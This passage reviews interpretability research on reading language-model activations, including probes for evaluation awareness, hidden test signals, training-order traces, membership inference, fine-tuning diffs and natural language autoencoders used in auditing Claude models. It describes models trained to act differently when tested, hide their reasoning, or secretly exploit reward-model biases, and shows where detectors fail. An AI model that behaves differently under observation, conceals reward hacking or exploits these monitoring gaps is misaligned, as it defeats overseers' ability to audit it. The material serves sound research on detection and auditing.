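The standard probe's labels follow the prompt's format almost exactly. If a user asked an ordinary question in multiple-choice form, the probe would nearly always label it a test. Results were nearly the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. Formal tone did not explain the false alarms, because the probe labelled almost none of the user messages as tests when DeepSeek rewrote them in academic language without changing their format. Stray answers that DeepSeek had added to some of the rewritten questions did not explain them either, because removing those answers raised the false alarm rate from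 between 55% and 70% to about 94%.

The standard probe's 0% on dialogue lines is weaker evidence against the probe than it appears, because Devbunova used only the first turn of each dialogue, and an opening line alone gives little hint that it comes from a benchmark. Even a perfect detector of text that looks like a test might not have flagged these lines.

### What training on all four cells leaves open

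Devbunova writes that the second probe learned the underlying concept. But each cell comes from a different source, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. Suppose the activations contain three yes-or-no features, none of which concerns testing: f for benchmark format, d for lines from the dialogue corpus, and r for text that DeepSeek has rewritten. A linear probe can then compute f + d − r:

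| Prompts | f | d | r | f + d − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dialogue lines | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| User messages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewritten messages | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This probe labels every prompt correctly at a threshold of 0.5. Devbunova's test set came from the same four sources as the training set, so it could not reveal the problem.

Two results suggest that something like this happened. The second probe labelled every dialogue line as a test, although those lines contain little sign of one. It also labelled none of 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. The model itself may not recognise these requests as tests, but a probe that had learned to recognise sources would also miss them.

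A stronger design would use several sources per cell and leave a different one out of each training run. It would also use DeepSeek to rewrite the benchmark questions, so that DeepSeek's style no longer predicts the label.

### Depth and steering in 35 models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Nguyen and colleagues' method to build probes for 35 open models and tested the probes on the Situational Awareness Dataset. The highest AUC was 0.86, for a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. The median best layer was 46% of the way through the network, and Nayan and colleagues conclude from this that models encode the setting early.

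The median is a poor guide to the best layer in any one model. The best layer was the first in one Phi-4 model, the last in two Qwen2 models, and past the midpoint in about four in ten models. If the best layers were scattered at random, their median would also be close to one half. Noël found that resampling the test prompts alone typically moved the best layer across 26% of the network. This also casts doubt on Manek's claim that the signal moves from late layers to early ones as models grow.

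Nayan and colleagues also report that a probe of the model's activations can still identify test prompts when added instructions mislead the model. They asked Gemma 2 9B directly whether prompts came from tests, and adding instructions around the prompts cut its accuracy from 58% to as little as 34%. A logistic regression probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUC of at least 0.98. However, the added instructions left the wording of the prompts intact, so a classifier based on words might also have kept working.

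Steering at a single layer changed three models' AUC for distinguishing transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use by at most 0.017. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at layers 4, 9 and 15 together lowered its AUC from 0.68 to 0.55, while steering along a random direction at the same layers changed it by 0.009.

One likely reason is that later layers reintroduce the original cues from other tokens, which is also why Li and colleagues had to edit several layers of Othello-GPT. But the comparison is confounded, because the single-layer tests used different models and steering at three layers is a stronger intervention overall. Steering Llama at one layer with the combined strength of all three edits would separate these explanations.

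The same intervention lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points when it pushed the model towards "ordinary use", and raised it by the same amount when it pushed towards "test". A model that behaves well only when it is being watched would be expected to show the opposite pattern. The direction clearly affects behaviour, but the result doesn't support reading it as the model's belief that it is being tested.

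### A model with a hidden signal

All these probes were scored against the source of each prompt, which does not show whether the model recognised a test. A model may take a user's exam question for a test, or a benchmark item for a real request. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it takes a prompt for a test.

They first trained the model on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to keep adding the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. In the main experiments, they included a statement that the model belonged to this family in the system prompt, a text placed before the conversation.

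The share of answers with the sign depended heavily on what the system prompt added about the setting:

| Prompts | Nothing added | "This is a test" | "This is not a test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The column headings paraphrase the added statements. The MMLU questions are the same in all three conditions, so the sign does not depend on format alone. Without an added statement, however, the model relied mainly on cues typical of exam questions. The sign tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions, but not on those where it had suggested that someone might be checking its behaviour. In tool-use tasks, the sign stayed rare even when the prompt included a statement that it was a test.

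Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether ten probes could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. Four used contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six used reasoning in which the original model had or had not mentioned a test. None of the probes was trained on the sign itself. Just before the model began to reason, the best probe overall and one of the contrast probes had these AUCs:

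| Prompts | Best probe | Contrast probe |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The BBH scores are uninformative because every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97. Of the other three sets, the best probe clearly beat chance only on WildChat. All four contrast probes had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

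The activations may still contain the information despite this failure. The probes came from the original model, and later training may have moved the relevant directions. A probe trained on the sign could test this. But an auditor who suspects unspoken awareness in a real model has no such sign to train on, so the experiment still measures how well existing probes would work in practice.

### Directions that steer but do not predict

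The contrast probe in the table was no better than chance at predicting the sign, but its direction was the most effective for steering. Steering towards "test" at six layers raised the share of HarmBench answers with the sign from 5% to 41%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in six other models, using the same kind of contrast. At the best layer, probes separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. But a prompt's probe score hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was below that for random directions. At least 94% of responses contained no such remark, which left little to predict. Yet steering along the probe's direction made such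 remarks more common in the four models where it was tried.

Suppose one entry of an activation, b, determines whether the sign appears and has a variance of 1, while another entry, t, depends on the topic and has a variance of 100. A probe with the direction b + t mostly measures the topic, and its score has a correlation of only 0.1 with b. Adding this direction to the activation still raises b, which makes the sign more likely. Successful steering therefore does not show that a probe would make a good detector, even when its direction includes what the model uses.

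### A property of the prompt or a belief of the model

A model's belief that it is being tested depends on the prompt's features, so a probe might detect either the belief the model forms from all of them or just one feature, such as multiple-choice format. "Belief" here means an internal state that affects many kinds of behaviour in the way that taking the situation for a test would.

A probe for whether the model believes it is being tested and a probe for the source of the prompt should give different results when the model is wrong about its situation. Donnelly and colleagues' model omits the sign on 95% of HarmBench prompts, which are tests, and adds it to 15% of WildChat conversations, which are not. In both cases, the belief probe should match the sign, while the source probe should match the source. The belief probe should also predict the sign better than a classifier given only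 the text.

Researchers could also check a probe by keeping the question fixed and changing the evidence about whether the model is being tested. With MMLU, adding one statement reduces the share of answers that show the sign from nearly all to almost none. A probe that detects format would score nearly the same with and without the statement, while the score of a probe that detects the model's belief should reverse. To rule out a probe that just detects the phrase "not a test", researchers could use indirect evidence, such as a deadline that only a real customer would have. They could also add a sentence saying that a different model is being tested, which should leave the score unchanged.

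The strongest evidence would come from running the same question in test and non-test conditions and swapping only the component of the activations along the probe's direction. If that component encodes the model's belief about whether it is being tested, the swap should change the sign of the probe's output, the model's answer when asked about its situation, and any behaviour specific to tests. It should not change the model's knowledge of the question's subject. Researchers could use random directions and a direction for "looks like an exam" as controls.

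*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to behave differently in tests, and separated the directions in its activations for recognising the situation from those for choosing an action. Pushing the activations along a recognition direction made the model act more as it does in tests, without a matching increase in remarks about being tested. Such experiments therefore have to measure more than the model's remarks.

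## What the model was trained on, and when

The wording of a prompt often gives a probe a shortcut, as multiple-choice questions did for the probes meant to detect tests. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tried to decode when in its training a language model had learned about a person, which the wording of the prompt does not reveal.

### Six stages and random names

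Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when someone was born or what they did for a living. Each name was replaced throughout with its own random string, such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not use facts about the person from its earlier training. The people were divided into six groups of about 2,700, and the model was trained on one group after another, with five passes (epochs) through each group's data.

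After the last stage, the researchers asked the model a type of question that was not in its fine-tuning data, such as what "sjdhf" means, and recorded the activations. They trained a logistic regression probe on 80% of the names to distinguish the first group from the last, then tested it on the other 20%, which the language model had been trained on but the probe had not.

Nothing in a held-out string indicates its group, so anyone with only the prompts would have to guess and would be right about 50% of the time. The link between string and stage exists only in the weights, so any decoding accuracy above that baseline must come from training.

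| Model and labels | Accuracy, first group against last |
|---|---|
| After the six stages | over 90% |
| After 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together | about 63% |
| All groups mixed together from the start | 50% |
| No fine-tuning | 50% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 50% |

When the groups had no order in training, the probe performed at chance, so the order must produce the signal. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", and more varied sentences, the probe's accuracy was about 80% after the six stages and 60% after the mixed training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same effect in three small Qwen2.5 models, and in Llama-3.1-8B with a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources (about 85%). The effect also appeared when the model was trained on each example only once.

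Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart than distant ones, especially early in training. The signal was strongest in the second half of the layers, at the end of the name and the end of the prompt.

The six groups' average activations, c₁ to c₆, also lie along a line in order of training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took the line's direction from the difference c₁ − c₆, which favours the right order for c₁ and c₆ but not for the four groups in between. A direction taken from c₅ − c₆ alone also put the earlier groups in order. Four fine-tuning runs, each with its own random names, gave roughly parallel lines, although only two of the runs helped define the direction. This suggests that the direction existed in the model before fine-tuning. The direction is faint, since the plane that best fits the six averages contains only about 1% of the variance of the activations.

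### Recency, amount of training or familiarity

A position on this line could reflect how recently the model trained on a name or how much it trained on it. Four experiments bear on the choice:

| Experiment | If the line tracks recency | If it tracks amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six equal stages | Groups in order | No differences | Groups in order |
| An extra stage on one earlier group | That group moves to the recent end | That group moves the same way | It moves to the recent end |
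| 15 epochs for one group instead of 5 | Little change | That group moves further | It moves further |
| 30 epochs on all groups mixed together | No differences | No differences | Smaller differences, same order |

Neither account fits every row. The extra stage rules out a third account, in which the line records when the model was first trained on a name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also consider the average time of all exposures to a name, but this fits the mixed training poorly. Measured in epochs on a single group, the average exposure times of the first and last groups start 25 epochs apart. Five mixed epochs cut the gap to 12.5, and thirty cut it to 3.6. But probe accuracy stayed mostly flat after the first few mixed epochs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that nothing in training pushes the model to erase a difference that does no harm.

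Familiarity, meaning how well the model currently remembers a name, would explain more, but a single scale of familiarity can't be all that the activations contain. Later stages make a model forget earlier ones, and extra training strengthens its memory. Consistent with this, names from stages the model hasn't reached yet lie at the far end of the line, level with or beyond the oldest names. But the first group eventually becomes indistinguishable on that line from names the model has never seen, while a second direction still separates the two.

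A more familiar name might also just make the model more confident. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model in two stages and computed 13 statistics for each example. Six measured properties of the activation, such as its length, and seven measured properties of the output, such as its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They sorted the examples into bins by one set of statistics at a time and discarded some until both stages had equal numbers in every bin. Probes trained on the remaining examples did about as well as probes trained on a random sample of the same size, except at two or three of the last ten token positions.

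The researchers also balanced the likelihood of the preceding tokens, which the training loss measures, and the uncertainty and variety of 20 sampled continuations. The continuations accounted for a few percentage points of accuracy at most of the positions, and the likelihoods accounted for almost none. Confidence and loss therefore explain part of the signal at some positions. The researchers balanced each set of measures separately, so a combination could explain more.

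The model can use this information, at least after being trained to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned it to identify which of two training stages a name came from, and it was right for 79.8% of names not included in the fine-tuning. They did not test whether a model relies on training order without such fine-tuning.

The signal is tied much more to names than to individual texts. In another experiment, every person appeared in both stages, but with different questions in each. Probes were only about 60% accurate at identifying which stage a particular question came from, and after mixed training they could not do it at all.

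Nobody has shown that activations reveal the order of a model's original training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and propose applying their line to pretraining in future work. Developers usually shuffle pretraining texts, and well-known names appear throughout them, so there may be no single date to find for many names.

### Whether a model knows a name

The contrast between names that appeared in a model's training data and names that didn't also exists outside such artificial set-ups. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by how well Gemma 2 answered questions about them. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest.

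They then used sparse autoencoders to turn the activation at each name's last token into features, and gave each feature the score

s = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active.

They ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name, which excludes a feature that responds only to famous films. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. The top feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name feature also responded to an invented player with the ordinary name Wilson Brown, so it does more than detect odd spellings. It was also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, though some of the titles may have appeared in the data in other contexts.

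The model uses these features. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost every question about unknown names and could even refuse one about a famous player. They had to push the activation by about twice its normal length, far outside its usual range. But removing the feature's direction from the weights, which involves no such push, sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the feature also made the later attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attend less to it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

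The names a model knows are mostly famous ones, and a probe that separates them from unknown names might be picking up their length or spelling. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) therefore compared 42 famous, 42 obscure but real and 42 invented names in each of four categories, using four Polish models. Linear probes separated famous from invented names with an AUC of at least 0.99, whereas token count alone gave 0.49 to 0.68. Choosing the best layer can't explain these scores, because when Brzezinka shuffled the labels and chose the best layer again, only one shuffle in twenty gave an AUC above 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the model. A measure of how concentrated the activity was on a few neurons also separated famous from obscure real names, with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00, so invented spellings are not the main cue.

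A model can recognise a name without being able to give facts about the person. The smallest Bielik model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet under strict grading the model didn't answer reliably about any of the 42 famous ones. The largest model answered reliably about 19. The four models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 attempts, even though their activations clearly distinguished the invented athletes.

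Gemma-4-12B sometimes refuses on its own. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered it along a familiarity direction and could raise its refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower its rate for unknown names from 73% to zero. But in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, the probe's score barely correlated with a real name's popularity (at most 0.11). In models adapted to Polish, the correlation was 0.28 to 0.57. A probe that separates real names from invented ones therefore does not necessarily measure how familiar a name is.

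### Whether a text was in the training data

Copyright holders may want to know whether a company trained its model on a particular book, and researchers may want to know whether it trained the model on their test questions. Determining this from the model is called membership inference. Most methods use the model's output, such as the probability it gives to the text, but some use its internal activity. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention patterns, on the hypothesis that attention is more concentrated when the model processes text it was trained on. *LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024) averages the activations over all tokens of a text and trains a small neural network on each layer's average.

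Testing methods for detecting training texts requires texts that the model has seen and comparable ones that it hasn't. Unseen texts are hard to find for a model trained on much of the web, so researchers have often used texts written after the training data ended. The WikiMIA dataset, for example, uses Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 as seen texts and pages on events after the start of 2023 as unseen texts. A classifier can tell the two sets apart without any access to the model.

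In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built such classifiers for eight datasets and beat the best published result on each. On WikiMIA, with false alarms limited to 5%, the best method that used a model found 43.2% of the texts in the training data. Searching the texts for dates found 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts found 94.7%. Even a one-month gap leaves clues. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and a computer vision conference had its submission deadline. Scientific papers from that month were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to the conference.

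The activation probes of Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, but a text-only classifier had 0.987, which left almost no room for activations to improve on the text alone. On papers from before and after a cutoff date, the probes reached 0.93 and simple text rules only 0.68. That gap is weak evidence that the probes detect training-set membership, because activations also contain much more information about a text's topic and period than simple rules can capture.

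Date matters less when the seen and unseen texts come from the same collection. For Pythia-12B, whose training data are public, the probes then did much worse, unless the researchers kept only unseen texts that shared little wording with the training data:

| Source | AUC, much shared wording allowed | AUC, little shared wording allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| arXiv papers | 0.58 | 0.80 |
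| PubMed | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Hacker News | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Web pages | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| GitHub code | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The stricter filter ensures that the unseen texts are new to the model, but it also selects unusual texts, which a probe can recognise by their content, so the higher scores can't be attributed to the model's memory. The lower scores are also somewhat inflated, because Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report the best layer. With 400 test texts, even a useless probe's AUC typically varies by about 0.03 between splits.

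*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one memorised text and one control always reached 100% accuracy, but only because it learned which tokens each text contained. Testing the probe on a text left out of its training avoids this problem. The paper also measures how well style alone separates memorised texts from controls, using paraphrases that keep a text's style but that the model can't recite.

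The cleanest evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tune themselves. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on one part of a collection and held back another. Classifiers given only the text performed near chance at telling the two parts apart. The models were mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The router chooses them using weighted sums of the activation, so its scores are already a linear readout.

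In a test on arXiv papers, these scores did not indicate membership before fine-tuning. Their AUC was 0.52 after one epoch of fine-tuning and 0.66 after two. It was also 0.66 when Tan and colleagues kept the router's weights fixed, so fine-tuning must have changed the router's input activations. Random weighted sums of the activation had an AUC of 0.59.

Classifiers that used the fine-tuned model's token probabilities, partly by comparing them with the original model's, did far better, with an AUC above 0.98 in all nine combinations of model and data. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, adding the router's scores still helped them find 3 to 9 percentage points more of the training texts.

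These results don't carry over directly to pretraining, where a model is usually trained on a text only once or a few times, among a vast number of others. For most kinds of text, membership in the pretraining data is at best weakly decodable. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) raises the open question of whether training mainly changes the information in the activations or how later layers read it out.

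### Traces of fine-tuning

Membership inference needs a candidate text. Someone who has a model both before and after fine-tuning can instead ask what the training was about, without any candidate. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference between the activations in the middle layer:

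δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before).

The texts are the same for both models, and averaging removes most of what is particular to each text, so δⱼ reflects a constant shift caused by the new weights. Minder and colleagues interpreted δⱼ by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model name related words, and by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations while that model generated text.

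Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give bad advice or to hide a secret word. One was trained only on lists of numbers, which gave it a preference for cats. When they steered this model with the difference δⱼ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cats. Across the models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words read from the difference were relevant to the fine-tuning.

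GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned, and a second language model graded its descriptions:

| What GPT-5 could use | Broad topic right | Most specific details right |
|---|---|---|
| Readouts of the difference | 82% | 24% |
| The readouts and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| No readouts, 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

The comparison shows that the readouts beat ordinary questioning, but it doesn't show that looking inside the model is necessary. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' output probabilities instead, and found more relevant words than the activation method in every condition tested. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) continues the work on the activation difference, decoding it by its estimated effect on the last layer and applying the method to hidden triggers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language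 Autoencoders* (2026) turns that difference into sentences.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting to uniform data. If every training document is about baking, a constant shift towards baking improves the predictions on all of them, and the training includes no other text on which the shift would make predictions worse. To test this, they replaced only the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δⱼ with its value in the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in two, as expected if the shift is harmful outside the fine-tuning data. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, they got slightly worse, but replacing components along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

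Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the trace. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it substantially, and with equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. The trace may have weakened partly because the models learned less. Llama 3.2 1B lost the trace quickly, but it also learned the false facts less well. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the added text impaired learning much less, yet the trace still shrank, which supports the explanation that the trace comes from uniform training data.

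Broad training seems to leave much weaker traces in a model's activations than narrow fine-tuning does. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chat assistant, and training on a wider subject area left a fainter trace than narrow training did. Researchers often test auditing methods on narrowly fine-tuned models because they know what those models learned. These tests may therefore overstate how well the methods would uncover an unwanted aim in a model with more varied training.

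## Reading activations out in ordinary language

A probe can detect only the property its labels define. An auditor who suspects something is wrong with a model, but doesn't know what, would first have to think of the right property to probe for. Newer methods translate an activation into ordinary text, which may mention something nobody thought to look for. But the translator is itself a language model, so the text can also include facts from the translator's own training or made-up claims.

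### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no labels. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a token's vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is an activation scaled to length 1, z the description and AR(z) the rebuilt activation, training minimises

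L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations, mostly from ordinary text. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. This is R² for the whole activation instead of a single target.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to smaller errors. The objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs it turned into gibberish while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they prompted to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty then limits how far the verbalizer drifts from readable text. The FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

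A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) does not guarantee that a description covers what an auditor cares about. Suppose an activation has one entry for the topic, with a variance of 100, and another for whether the model represents the situation as a test, with a variance of 1. A description that gives the topic exactly but never mentions tests has an FVE of 100/101, or about 0.99.

The two copies could also develop a private code, in which the text means something different to the reconstructor than to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

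### Tests on three Claude models

The researchers trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. In five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, though some gains were small. For example, accuracy for Opus 4.6 on a set of classification tasks rose from 83% to 86%.

The descriptions also included user traits implied by the context, such as gender or occupation. As with probes for user attributes, these may reveal no more than the text itself does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model given the full text would do well on all five tests, and they use the tests only to compare autoencoders and stages of training.

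Editing a description gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether the text matches something the model uses. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the second line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and it may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

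Another experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, which produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction did. The edit did not mention the numbers the model then chose. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not reappear when the researchers tried the public version of the model.

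### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations referred to that language long before the model switched to it, as if the user were a Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers therefore suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

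In another case, the model reported the correct result of a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate method, which traces how features in the activations contribute to an output, supported this.

The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning them. The researchers generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens from each response, and flagged the response if a language model found any reference to being tested. More than 5% of responses were flagged in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those sets no response openly mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for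 ordinary use of its chatbot.

These percentages depend on the number of tokens described per response. If a description wrongly refers to a test once in 1,000 tokens, describing 50 tokens per response produces at least one false alarm in about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Comparing the rates with those in ordinary use is therefore more informative than any single rate.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changes when it should. When they rewrote the prompts in 11 sets of tests to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every set, though several differences were within the noise. They also steered the model along a direction for "being tested" on six sets. The rate rose in all six when they steered towards it and fell when they steered away.

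The first check does not rule out that the verbalizer is responding to the prompt's format, a doubt that also applied to probes for test awareness, because a realistic prompt also looks less like a benchmark. Steering keeps the prompt fixed, but the steering direction came from a prompt about testing, so a verbalizer that detects only the topic of testing would also pass. The descriptions do reflect something related to tests in the activations, but it is still unclear whether this is a belief that affects the model's behaviour.

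### A model with a hidden motive

Researchers also tested the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a known fault. They had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits. According to Anthropic, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use the autoencoder but not the training data, and in less than 3% with other tools.

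Some descriptions named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the study. Naming the study therefore shows that the altered model had learned about it, which is what the agent needed to find out, but not that the activation being described contained the name.

### Training a model to answer questions

An autoencoder's description may leave out the property a researcher wants to know about. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Barez and colleagues explain that a commercial language model writes the training examples. Each has a prompt that gives the target model a goal or persona, a question about it, and the answer. For example, the prompt may tell the target model to talk like a pirate, and the question may be about its tone.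 The model being trained learns to answer from the target model's activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training data to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task of predicting the words before or after the tokens whose activations the reader receives. Their reader, called an activation oracle, is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and an early layer adds a target activation v to the activation h at each placeholder:

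h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so that activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

They then applied the oracles to models with facts or habits from later fine-tuning, which the oracles had never encountered:

| What the oracle has to find | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% (best earlier method using activations) |
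| A hidden instruction that the model follows | 59% | 52% (best earlier method using activations) |
| Facts about fictional people, given only their names | about 14% | about 5% (same reader without training) |

The last row is for open models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35% of such facts right. The oracles could not have supplied the secret words or the facts from memory, because their own weights did not contain them. The score on the fictional people may be low partly because the target models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about these people, though they answered more than 80% of open questions.

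Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and rarely express uncertainty. A question also gives the oracle a hint. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker, the oracle can easily guess "yes", so an unprompted description that mentions Russian is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points.

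### Knowledge from the reader

Suppose a reader receives the activations for "United States" and a question about the country's currency. It may find "dollar" in the activations, or it may find only the country and already know the currency. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much the second route explains. They compared readers with the same language model given the original text and no activations, on six kinds of question from earlier studies:

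| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader trained on LatentQA data | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Reader without training (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Same model, text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These questions therefore can't show that a reader finds anything beyond the input text. Li and colleagues showed that a reader can recover this text even from activations alone. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations at all tokens, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. Its accuracy also averaged 0.64.

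Li and colleagues also fine-tuned target models on facts about fictional people, which the readers had not learned. When the facts fitted a name's usual associations, such as its likely country, the LatentQA reader for Llama named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the reader's answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones. The reader got nothing right when the facts used invented countries, foods and games.

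In the reverse experiment, the reader had been trained on facts about the fictional people and the target model had not. The reader's answers still matched those facts for 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the attribute. Guessing would score at least about 10%, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so Li and colleagues are too strict when they write that a faithful reader would score zero. But the higher scores suggest that the reader identified the name and answered from its own training.

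Later results from activation oracles partly answer the critique. The oracles missed most of the facts that only the target model had learned, but they recovered some, so readers can convey information that isn't in the input.

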